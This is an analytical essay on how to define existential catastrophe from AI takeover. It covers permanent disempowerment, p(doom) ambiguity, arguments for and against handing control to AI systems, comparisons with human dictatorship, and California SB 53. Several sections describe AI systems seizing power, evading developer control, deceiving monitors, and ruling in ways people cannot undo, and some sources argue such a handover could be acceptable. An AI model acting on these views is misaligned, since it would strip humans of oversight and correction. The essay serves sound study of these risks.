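*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. A terminal outcome need not kill anyone. Examples include a life sentence in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a whole people. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years would not be terminal, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. A comfortable life under AI rule could be terminal if people could never escape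 it and it drastically limited what they could become.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk more exactly, as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". An existential catastrophe occurs if the threat comes true.

The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this definition in 2020 to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He didn't mention extinction separately because it also destroys that potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, and Ord uses it to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans bring into being.

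Bostrom's older paper divides existential disasters into four classes. In the table, the AI examples for bangs and shrieks are his own, and the examples for the other two classes adapt his to AI.

| Class | What happens | How AI could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a computer |
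| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never develop into something more advanced | AI rulers freeze technology for good |
| Shriek | An advanced civilisation arises, but a very narrow version of what was possible and desirable | A superintelligence takes over and carries out the wrong goals |
| Whimper | An advanced civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value | AI systems compete until only what helps them spread is left |

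A badly designed superintelligence could therefore cause a bang or a shriek, depending on whether it kills everyone. Most takeovers that people survive would be shrieks.

In 2013 Bostrom renamed the types of existential catastrophe human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. A takeover that people survive would usually be a flawed realisation, in which civilisation masters nearly all possible technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, with no feasible way to put this right. Historians would have to agree on what is valuable to establish that a flawed realisation had occurred, though not to establish that a civilisation had stagnated. The concept of existential catastrophe is therefore partly moral.

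A failed takeover that killed 99% of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, whereas a successful one that killed no one might be. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99%.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this threshold is unnecessarily high because it excludes planetary-scale suffering that humanity can endure. Bostrom had anticipated part of the objection, noting that a disaster is not acceptable just because humanity can endure it. But a label that leaves out billions of deaths is a poor guide for anyone mainly concerned about those deaths.

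### Judging by results or by expectations

Suppose AI systems seize power in 2030, apparently for good, but their coalition collapses in 2090 and people regain control. Almost everyone alive in 2031 would have called the takeover an existential catastrophe, and it was one if we judge it by what people could reasonably expect at the time, but not if we judge it by its results.

Greaves considers both approaches reasonable. If we judge by results, we can never be sure that an event was an existential catastrophe, since a regime that looks permanent may still end. We would also have to count some innocent acts as catastrophes. For example, helping a stranger across the road might cause a small delay that changes which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds it a little strange, though not clearly wrong, to call the good deed an existential catastrophe.

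On the other approach, an existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probability. For a takeover, the condition is

(*E* − *T*) / (*E* − *X*) > *α*.

Here *E* is the expected value of the future as things stand, *T* is its expected value once the takeover has happened, and *X* is its expected value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. Greaves suggests 90% for the threshold *α* but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

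Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, a future under AI rule 1, and extinction 0. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, the future has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1, or 80.2. A takeover would reduce this to 1, a loss of about 99%, and would therefore be an existential catastrophe on either threshold.

But if the chance was already 98%, the future was worth only 2.98 before the takeover. The takeover then destroys about 66% of the expected value, which passes the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. Greaves points out that when an outcome is almost certain, its arrival changes the expected value little, so it may not count as a catastrophe. This is awkward in the case of AI, because the people most convinced a takeover is coming have the least reason to call it catastrophic when it arrives. They could avoid this result by measuring the loss from an earlier date, before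 the takeover became so likely.

It can also be hard to say when the catastrophe happens. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else hopes to overthrow it until they learn that they can't. If we judge an event by how much it lowers people's expectations, this discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to judge an event by what it causes. By that test, the catastrophe was the takeover, because the discovery did not make the regime permanent.

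The difference would matter in a world like the one *AI 2027* describes, where humans lose their last plausible chance of control during a cheerful holiday season. On Greaves's preferred test, an existential catastrophe could happen that December with hardly anyone noticing.

### What "potential" means

Most definitions of existential catastrophe, including Ord's, refer to lost potential, and Greaves considers three things this could mean. One is the value of the best future that is still possible. By this measure, humanity would lose no potential if a dictatorship took over the world but people had a 1% chance of one day overthrowing it, because the best future would still be possible.

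Carlsmith has a similar worry about AI rulers. They could always choose to hand power back or build a wonderful civilisation, but only in the sense that he could always choose to jump out of a window. If a future counts as possible merely because somebody could choose it, hardly any takeover would destroy humanity's potential.

Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. Greaves rejects this too, since many worrying scenarios are catastrophes precisely because humanity is not expected to act well. The remaining option is expected value without that assumption, so Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions based on expected value.

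She would allow one addition, which is to require that the loss be permanent, as Bostrom does. If a sadist created and tortured an astronomical number of people this century, and life afterwards returned to normal, the loss of expected value might be as large as in extinction. Requiring permanence would exclude this case and keep attention on more realistic ones. It would also exclude a period of AI rule that everyone knew would be short.

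### Carlsmith's last two premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* keeps the question of whether AI systems take power apart from the question of how bad that would be. Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. The first four are that it becomes possible to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power, that there are strong incentives to build them, that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and that some of the unsafe ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. The last two are:

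5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives the fifth premise a 40% chance if the first four are true, and the sixth a 95% chance if the first five are true. Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5.1%. Leaving out the sixth gives 5.4%, so it hardly changes his total. Someone who accepted his other estimates but thought the disempowerment only 50% likely to be a catastrophe would get 2.7%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

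The sixth premise is a separate step because someone could accept that AI systems will take all the power and still expect the future to go well. The premise would be false if AI systems that escaped human control tended to create good futures anyway. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to hope for this on the grounds that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same, objectively right goals. Greater intelligence would not make an AI system built to lose at chess see that it ought to win. He takes other reasons more seriously, such as the possibility that the systems are conscious and happy or share some of our values, but admits that he has not thought much about this premise.

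Dung's argument stops a step earlier, at the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2100, of which he gives extinction as one example. A reader could accept the whole argument and still not know whether the result would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's sixth premise also covers only disempowerment that humans did not intend. He does not think humans have a deep right to rule the AI systems they build, and he thinks sharing power with them may be right if people choose it deliberately and understand the choice. Bostrom's definition also covers futures that humans choose. He writes that even if a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, there would still be an existential risk, because humanity might choose badly. A voluntary handover to AI would fall outside Carlsmith's argument but could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

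### The Solar System and four billion galaxies

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, used an example to show how much "doom" and existential catastrophe can differ. In his example, AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and take everything else within reach, about four billion galaxies. People there might be safe, healthy and rich, but if each galaxy had about 100 billion stars, humanity would have kept one star in 400 billion billion. Nesov argues that this is plainly a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

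Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length. He also estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or about 10³² lives of a century each. A future confined to Earth would therefore contain one ten-quadrillionth of the possible lives. The loss is that large only if the value of a future is proportional to the number of good lives in it. Someone who thinks that one flourishing planet achieves most of what matters would see a much smaller loss. This is the question about insatiable morality that Bales raised.

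*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* calls an outcome like this likely if AI development continues on its current course. Even AI systems that care only slightly about people could share good technology with them using few resources, so people might live very well on a tiny allowance of matter and computing power.

Many people would not call this doom. But people who work on AI often sum up their outlook in a single number, their p(doom), and nobody has fixed what the number includes. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to extinction and other horrors, and a 70% to 78% chance to survival in comfort with almost none of the universe. Their p(doom) might be 20%, while their chance of existential catastrophe is

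20% + 70% = 90%, up to 20% + 78% = 98%.

One forecast in the LessWrong debate puts the chance of literal extinction at 10% to 30%, but the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment at 90% to 95%. Views like this leave only a 2% to 10% chance that humanity keeps most of its potential.

Nesov suspects that some people defend a low p(doom) in public while expecting AI systems to end up with nearly everything. The ambiguity of the term can also help pessimists, who might announce a very high p(doom) that includes moderate disempowerment and leave listeners to assume that it is all extinction. "Existential risk" is more precise, but it can still be misunderstood. Nesov mentions Ben Mann of Anthropic, who put existential risk at 0% to 10% in an interview. If Mann meant extinction, the estimate is ordinary, but in Bostrom's sense it would be unusually optimistic.

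*Levels of Doom*, a post from the same debate, separates extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a good future in which people are free to become as capable as the most advanced AI systems. Disempowerment causes confusion because it falls between the other two. Many people already feel that they have little power and are content, so they see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia. Others assume that disempowerment leads to extinction. The post adds that "doom" is also unclear about timing, since people may disagree about when to judge the outcome. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, people are thriving in late 2029 but dead in 2030.

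### One forecast, four totals

An imagined forecast shows the effect of the threshold. Its six outcomes do not overlap, and their probabilities add up to 100%. "Loss of all say" means people decide nothing important, even locally. The last column assumes that what AI systems do with the universe does not count towards humanity's potential.

| Outcome | Chance | Extinction | Most people dead | Loss of all say | Loss of 99% of potential |
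|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most people die, and AI systems rule the rest | 8% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A failed takeover kills most people, but the survivors rebuild | 2% | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nearly everyone lives, with no say | 50% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People govern the Solar System, and AI systems take the rest | 22% | No | No | No | Yes |
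| People stay in control | 8% | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **100%** | **10%** | **20%** | **68%** | **90%** |

Four people could share this forecast and still report risks of 10%, 20%, 68% and 90% if they used different thresholds for existential catastrophe. These thresholds don't simply run from strict to loose, because the failed takeover counts if the test is how many people die, but not if the test is whether humanity loses its say or its potential.

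The last column depends heavily on its assumption. If a civilisation of AI systems could fulfil the potential of Earth-originating life as well as humans could, then none of the outcomes in the table would necessarily be an existential catastrophe, even the one where everyone dies.

Whether such a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the 99% threshold. A civilisation that kept 1% of the reachable universe would still have about 40 million galaxies, and its future could be better than anything people have imagined. One participant in the debate therefore applies the term only to losses of more than 99.999%. A loss of that size would still leave about 40,000 galaxies. The same person suggests measuring what remains instead of what is lost, using the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024 as the unit. A future worth less than 1,000 such units would count as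 extremely bad. An astonishingly good future would then avoid the label, however much better it might have been. The Solar System case would depend on how many people lived there, how well they lived and for how long.

### Whether the word "existential" misleads

The most common complaint is that the name "existential catastrophe" should apply only to catastrophes in which people cease to exist. When people call a war existential for a country, they mean that it might destroy the country, and they would think it dishonest to use the word for slower growth. One commenter compares the term to "meme", which Richard Dawkins coined and the public then redefined, and says the public has already redefined Bostrom's term too.

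Nesov replies that "extinction" already means everybody dying. Keeping Bostrom's meaning also reminds people that decisions over the next few years could determine the far future. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint but thinks it shows only that the concept should have a better name. She adds that the term arguably does concern the existence of something, perhaps a flourishing future for humanity.

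These are good reasons to have the concept, but they don't make the word any clearer. Someone who hears that existential risk is 90% will probably imagine a 90% chance of being killed, even though Bostrom's 2002 definition also includes catastrophes that people survive.

### Whether people can lose what they never had

A deeper objection is that most people judge the future against what they have now. They have never owned a galaxy, so they see failing to get one as a disappointment, not a horror like being killed. It seems absurd to them to call both existential catastrophes.

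Nesov answers that the galaxies in a sense already belong to humanity, because it is the only intelligent species known to be in a position to claim them. This is the status quo until someone builds AI that can take them. Nesov also argues that people don't have to choose between distant galaxies and their own safety, since preparing much more carefully before building superintelligence would improve the prospects for both.

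Another participant doubts that humanity would get the galaxies even without AI. Orbiting debris might block access to space, or people might decide that other galaxies would take too many resources to reach. It would be odd to call such a civilisation doomed if everyone in it was flourishing. Nesov says there is time to solve those problems too, if humanity does not rush.

If value grows in proportion to resources, the doubt weakens the case less than it seems to. A 1% chance of four billion galaxies is worth an expected 40 million galaxies, which is still vastly more than one star. Giving less weight to events further in the future weakens the case far more. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so someone who discounted the future by even 0.01% a year would place practically no value on reaching it. One participant thinks different discount rates explain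 part of the disagreement over p(doom). The people who first worked on existential risk had unusually low discount rates and were never pressed to spell out their definition. When the field grew quickly, newcomers with higher discount rates began to use p(doom) very differently.

Bostrom argues that even people who care only about those now alive should not ignore the resources of the universe. With advanced enough technology, people might live as long as their resources lasted, so a larger share could mean a longer life. In his older paper, he writes that if a desirable future had to include as many as possible of the people alive today, a safe transition that took eighty years would itself be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would have died by then. He left open whether "desirable" should be understood that way.

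Some critics also think the Solar System case is too unlikely to include in the definition, because an AI system would have to take most of the universe and yet respect human boundaries. Nesov expects this outcome, since an AI system would give up little by sparing people but a lot by sharing the universe. Nesov also argues that the meaning of a word should not depend on which future its user expects, because people with different forecasts would then misunderstand one another without noticing.

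### Whose potential it is

Bostrom's definition is about Earth-originating intelligent life, which presumably includes AI systems built on Earth. If so, the galaxies would not be lost, since one kind of Earth-originating life would have them. A commenter goes further and argues that AI systems willing to leave people a whole solar system must have values somewhat like ours, so they would probably do broadly good things with everything else.

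Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we value. But the definition also requires the future to be desirable, and one of his examples of a flawed realisation is a rich civilisation of machines with no conscious experience. Whether AI systems that controlled the galaxies would fulfil Earth's potential or waste it therefore depends on what they were like and what they did there.

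The second half is weaker. Greenblatt guessed that most of his reason to expect AI systems to spare people is that they may trade with distant or hypothetical parties, and a system that spares people because it expects a reward need not share their values. A system that cares very slightly about people might also leave them one star, with almost no effect on what it does with the other galaxies.

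For Nesov, "the future of humanity" means a future that humanity would endorse as its own. This could include people who had become quite unlike biological humans, or AI systems that people were glad to have as successors. A takeover by AI systems does not meet this condition just because they were built on Earth. Nesov adds that if early AI systems failed to align the far more capable systems that came after them, those later systems could displace both humanity and the early AI systems.

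### Reporting the outcomes separately

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats three endpoints separately rather than setting a single threshold. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment is an irrecoverable loss of influence, which could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous.

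Extinction and permanent disempowerment need different evidence. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all die. Permanent disempowerment doesn't require a disaster, but anyone who predicts it has to explain why people could never recover their influence. It isn't enough to show that people have no influence today or that they failed to recover it by a certain date.

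The endpoints can also overlap, since extinction ends human influence too. In the imagined forecast, the 68% chance of losing all influence already includes the 10% chance of extinction, so adding the two would count that 10% twice.

The paper defines extinction as the end of *Homo sapiens*, whereas Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth. The paper classifies human extinction as an existential catastrophe because it assumes that humanity's prospects would disappear with the species. It notes that this classification would need revising if successors could carry on those prospects.

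Nesov similarly advises forecasters to drop the term "doom" and say how likely they think permanent disempowerment is, and whether they count it as a disaster. Only extreme forecasts are clear without this. Someone who gives extinction a 95% chance, or existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense a 2% chance, must think it very unlikely that people will survive but lose almost everything else.

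## Whether a future run by AI systems would be bad

Whether humans will permanently lose power is a separate question from whether that would be bad. A future run by AI systems might be bad because people fare badly, because they fare well but don't govern themselves, or because the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with what they control. Each of these three problems could occur without the other two.

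| World | People fare badly | People do not govern themselves | AI systems do nothing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People run a poor, crowded territory on Earth, while happy and creative AI systems fill the galaxy | Yes | No | No |
| A kind AI ruler that nobody can remove looks after everyone, while other AI systems live good lives across the galaxy | No | Yes | No |
| People govern a rich Solar System, while machines with no feelings turn the other stars into paperclips | No | No | Yes |

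Many arguments about AI rule address objections that the other side hasn't raised. For example, some people promise that humans would be comfortable when the objection is that humans would have no vote, or point to a galaxy full of happy AI systems when the objection is that humans would go hungry.

### The case for sharing the future

Barnett expects that even AI systems that don't share our goals will be conscious and use many of the same social and moral concepts as humans. If so, he sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than humans do, and he calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless". He would give AI systems some control of the future, just as people let their children inherit the world without requiring them to hold the same values.

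Few people now regret the decline of the European aristocracy. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable, and most other people eventually gained. Humans might similarly hold a shrinking share of a richer world. This comparison assumes that the law would keep protecting humans after they lost power. It also assumes that AI systems have lives that can go well or badly, as humans do, but nobody knows whether this is true.

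If they do, their numbers might entitle them to most of the power. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) suggests giving political rights to digital minds, which could then come to make nearly all decisions without seizing power. On this view, refusing digital minds the vote would disenfranchise far more beings than granting it would. If there were a thousand AI voters for every human voter, humans would have about 0.1% of the votes.

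Majority rule is harder to defend when one side can copy itself before an election. A fair voting rule would have to specify who may make copies and which copies get a vote.

Bales points out that even if AI systems had a just claim to rule once they existed, it would not follow that people should create them. If a government moved a million settlers into a small province, the settlers' grandchildren would have as good a claim to vote there as anyone else, but the original residents would still have been right to object to the plan. Humans are in the residents' position, except that they also decide whether to let the settlers in.

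Barnett's charge that favouring humans is arbitrary also needs an answer, because people have often claimed that only their own kind mattered and been badly wrong. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) defends some favouritism with Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. Parents can care most about their own children and still feel compassion for strangers. Humans could likewise put humanity first and still give AI systems some consideration.

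The closeness people feel to other humans is a good reason for them to protect one another, but a weaker reason for them to rule. A mother may feed her own child first, but that doesn't entitle her to take away her neighbours' votes. People also don't always feel closest to their own species, since someone might feel closer to an AI companion of many years than to most humans.

### What the AI systems would care about

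On Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that AI systems may deserve rights, and he would welcome a compromise that respected those rights. But he doesn't expect AI systems that can defeat humanity to compromise, and he thinks they might not value beauty or try to prevent suffering.

Barnett and Karnofsky are partly imagining different AI systems. Barnett's systems live under the law and think about morality much as we do, while Karnofsky's have won a conflict. But even in the peaceful case, shared moral concepts would be only mildly reassuring, because it is possible to understand trust and kindness very well and still exploit them, as con artists do.

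Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, also considers total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing in total, whoever enjoys it. He argues that, on this view, work to align AI systems with human preferences is not obviously beneficial and may well be neutral. Such work would clearly be valuable if it made future minds more likely to be conscious, but Barnett wants to see an argument that it would.

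A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that nearly all the value in the future will come from deliberate efforts to create it, and very little from ordinary economic activity. Suppose computers running minds designed to be happy produce a thousand times as much wellbeing as the same computers doing ordinary work. A civilisation that devoted just 1% of its computers to happy minds would get about ten times as much wellbeing from that 1% as from the other 99%. The value of the future would therefore depend heavily on whether anyone in charge wanted to create good lives. Some humans want this, and nobody knows whether misaligned AI systems would.

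Defenders of AI rule can answer that we don't know what future humans will want either. Future humans will share our biology and much of our upbringing, so their values are easier to guess, but those values may still be bad. Bentham's Bulldog points out that most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals, who vastly outnumber us, and might neglect digital minds in the same way.

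The essay compares three futures. In the first, wise decision-makers find the right values and act on them. In the second, they follow a compromise between reasonable moral views, which Bentham's Bulldog guesses would achieve less than 10% as much. In the third, nobody aims at any particular set of values, and the result is worth less than 10% of the compromise. Bentham's Bulldog expects the third future if humans keep control, which would mean losing more than 99% of what was possible.

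These guesses depend on how sharply moral theories disagree. If only total wellbeing matters, the best possible future might consist of an immense number of lives barely worth living. On a rival theory, an extra life makes the world better only if it is happy enough, so the same future could be worse than an empty universe. Someone who thinks many futures would be about equally good has much less reason to fear human control.

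Before Bentham's Bulldog would trust AI systems with control, the systems would also have to pass demanding tests. They would need to be aligned, have stable preferences, reason well about ethics and change their minds when they find good arguments. People would let them make smaller decisions before larger ones. The essay calls giving control to misaligned systems "extremely bad". Its argument therefore supports a deliberate handover, but gives no reason to expect a good outcome from a takeover by systems that nobody chose.

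### A kind ruler nobody can remove

In one hypothetical case, an AI system cures diseases, keeps the peace and asks people what they want before it acts. It has always ruled in their interests, but they could not remove it.

Many people would say that humans ruled by AI systems were free if nobody stopped them from doing what they wanted. Philosophers call this kind of freedom negative liberty. On the republican view, these humans would still be dominated. Sparrow thinks that anyone who has had to anticipate a powerful person's moods will recognise the problem, and mentions women and employees in particular.

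One objection is that everyone already lives at the mercy of others. The rest of humanity could easily rob or kill any one of us, yet the law protects most people well enough. However, the rest of humanity cannot make decisions as one person can, and in a democracy lawmakers need votes. A closely coordinated coalition of AI systems could change its policy overnight without consulting anyone else.

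Bentham's Bulldog doubts that having a say matters for its own sake, because we already let representatives decide for us, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks the public must vote on how to develop cancer treatments. But voters can dismiss their representatives, children get the vote when they grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment. The comparisons support letting experts make decisions, but much less so if nobody can ever refuse or replace those experts.

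Self-government also matters to people who value it only for its results. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity that lets us choose and pursue everything else we value. If people cannot remove a ruler, they cannot correct its mistakes or their own mistake in trusting it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, the AI system Consensus-1 provides generously for people before it exterminates them.

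A small calculation separates the two reasons for wanting a say. Suppose the future is worth 100 to people if the ruler stays kind, 60 if they govern themselves, and nothing if the ruler turns on them. Someone who values only welfare should accept the ruler if the chance that it stays kind is above 60%. Someone who would also deduct 20 points for living under domination should accept it only if that chance is above

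60 / (100 − 20) = 75%.

If the deduction is more than 40 points, they should refuse even when the ruler's kindness is certain.

Someone who cares only about welfare therefore has no reason to object to a ruler known to be kind and better at governing. They would object to the risk that the ruler turns out otherwise. For someone who also values freedom from domination, better evidence that the ruler is kind removes only part of the problem.

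Republicans also have some reason to favor AI rule, because humans constantly dominate one another. Luck notes that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like minds could maintain a state free of domination. An AI ruler might protect people from violent husbands, corrupt police officers and bullying employers, but it would replace these many masters with one they could never escape.

Republicans might also accept AI government if people could end it. A 2026 podcast from Forethought discusses elected AI representatives and whether humans should be able to take back control after a handover. Being able to take back control would answer much of Sparrow's complaint, but only if people could do it against the AI system's wishes and knew when they needed to. A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs* points out that a president who bases every decision on an AI system's briefings may already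 have handed over the decisions. Citizens would be in the same position if they relied on their AI ruler to tell them how well it was ruling.

### Compared with extinction

For the people alive at the time, a comfortable life under AI rulers would be far better than death. Luck compares building superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most people accept the small risk of a crash because they expect to land safely, but nobody would board if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days. If domination by even a friendly AI system is bad, and the alternatives to building superintelligence are no worse, we should not build it.

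Someone can think domination by AI systems is a good enough reason not to build superintelligence and still greatly prefer domination to extinction, just as passengers on a hijacked plane still hope that it lands safely.

Extinction would be better than AI rule only if life under that rule were so bad that people would rather not live it. That could happen if the AI systems had a use for people and ignored their suffering, as humans do with many farm animals. AI systems with no use for people would have little reason to keep them alive in misery.

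Survival under AI rule might also be temporary. Bales notes that humanity now has some protection from extinction because people who care whether it survives make many of the decisions. AI rule would remove that protection. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that the rulers decided people were no longer worth keeping, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Someone who cares only about total wellbeing in the universe would rank the outcomes very differently. If happy AI systems fill the galaxies whether or not humans survive, human extinction barely changes the total. Extinction might even raise the total if AI systems turned resources into happiness more efficiently than people do. Philosophers call an imaginary being with this ability a utility monster, and have long used it to object to utilitarianism.

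AI Frontiers warns that some people in the AI industry take this conclusion seriously. When someone asked the computer scientist Richard Sutton about AI causing human extinction, he said "I think it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back.

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a compromise in which AI systems with a great capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive the other 0.01%. If the resources comprise four billion galaxies, the human share is 400,000 galaxies, which is far more room than AI Frontiers suggests by comparing it to a terrarium.

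The essay is more persuasive about cases where people must choose between a guarantee of human survival and a chance of a universe full of happy AI systems. A utilitarian might take the chance, but most people would not want anybody to make that choice for them. This is a reason to worry about who builds AI, even if a peaceful division of the universe would be perfectly fair.

### Compared with rule by a few humans

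A small group of people with obedient AI systems could rule as completely as a coalition of AI systems could. Davidson (2025) compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and leans towards AI takeover being less bad, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

He first compares how humans and AI systems come about. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people. Developers try to reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. An average AI system might therefore live up to human moral standards better than an average person does.

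But an average person doesn't seize the world, and an average AI system might not either. Suppose we score how well a human or AI system would use absolute power, and that three equally likely kinds of human score 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, while three equally likely kinds of AI system score 1, 8 and 9. The AI systems average 6 and the humans average 5. If only those scoring below 5 would seize power, though, the human usurper scores 4 and the AI usurper scores 1. The AI usurper does worse because we know much less about what AI systems will value, so the bad cases could be much worse.

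Davidson thinks this overstates the danger, because anyone who refrains from seizing power does so mostly out of a willingness to cooperate, obey the law and accept correction. Someone with a good goal could still seize power to achieve it. If an AI system's score did not affect whether it seized power, the average AI usurper in the example would score 6 and be better than the human one. Davidson expects the truth to lie in between, because a takeover would show that developers had failed to make AI systems accept human control, and would suggest that they had also done less well at giving the systems good values.

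The people most willing to seize control of the world are likely to be unusually self-absorbed, manipulative or callous. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI system, even one with very strange goals. For anyone whose greatest fear is deliberate torture, this is the strongest reason to prefer an AI ruler.

Davidson also expects AI systems to make fewer disastrous mistakes than human rulers, for example when dealing with threats or dangerous new technology. This advantage is smaller if the human rulers have obedient AI advisers and listen to them.

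The argument's main weakness is that it extrapolates from the polite chatbots of early 2025. Davidson acknowledges that developers will increasingly train AI agents on automated tasks, which reward making steady progress and ignoring anything the job doesn't need. An AI system with mostly such drives might fill the future with efficient activity that has no value to anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit this worry better than they fit the picture of AI systems as kinder than people, since they pursued their task recklessly, though without cruelty.

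Forethought's work on power concentration shows how bad the alternative of rule by a few humans could be. *Extreme power concentration*, which Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Decent rulers might also become worse once nobody could punish them. AI systems could enforce a dictator's values forever, even after the dictator died. Even a benevolent ruler might make one set of moral blind spots permanent, as the Romans or Victorians would have done if they had been able to.

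Hadshar also gives reasons for hope but does not find them very convincing. AI might create so much wealth that rulers could keep everyone rich at little cost to themselves. Rulers who were completely secure would no longer need to censor or torture their opponents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Some people might take power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race to build unsafe AI.

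Someone who cares mainly about the welfare of people alive today may well disagree with Davidson's ranking. His argument is largely about how well the rulers would use the future, and deaths during the takeover could matter more to such a person. Greenblatt's average death toll for an AI takeover is about half of humanity, twice the share of Cambodians that the Khmer Rouge killed. That person's ranking would reverse if AI systems had a slight but reliable concern for people, or if the human rulers were likely to be sadists.

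For someone who values freedom from domination, the two outcomes are much closer. Nearly everyone would live under a power they could not check, whether AI systems or people held it. They might not mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes voters who are happy with their growing wealth while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people hear. Human rule has an advantage if the rulers' deaths or quarrels would give people a chance to regain power, but that advantage would disappear if AI systems enforced a dictator's wishes after his death.

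The comparison also depends on whether AI systems have interests of their own. If they do, a human dictator's obedient AI workforce might contain billions of beings with no say in what they do or even want. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* raises the possibility that aligning such systems would violate their rights, since they may be owed some freedom to determine their own values. AI rule could be better in this respect, but only if the rulers treated other AI systems well. A coalition could also build obedient servants, who might fare no better than a human dictator's if its members placed no value on preventing suffering.

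## How laws, surveys and forecasts draw the line

People who write laws and surveys have to define a disaster before philosophers agree on how bad AI rule would be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to think about losing control of AI. The more common view treats it as a hazard, like a gas leak, which matters because of the deaths or damage it may cause. The other treats it as a harm in itself. A takeover that kills nobody may not count as a harm on the first view, but it clearly does on the second.

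### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

American state laws take the first view. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

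- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 was a political choice. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as 100.

Any takeover would meet the third condition, but evading control counts only if enough deaths, injuries or losses could follow. If AI systems emptied bank accounts and locked companies out of their data centres without hurting anyone, the takeover would count because of the lost property, and probably as theft too. But if the AI systems ruled through officials who took their advice, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, everyone might keep their home and savings, and the harm would reach neither threshold. A gradual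 sale of control would probably not count either, because the sellers agree to the price and thousands of separate deals are hard to call a single incident.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so a loss of control that hurts no one doesn't count under that clause. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. This clause comes closest to covering a quiet takeover because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

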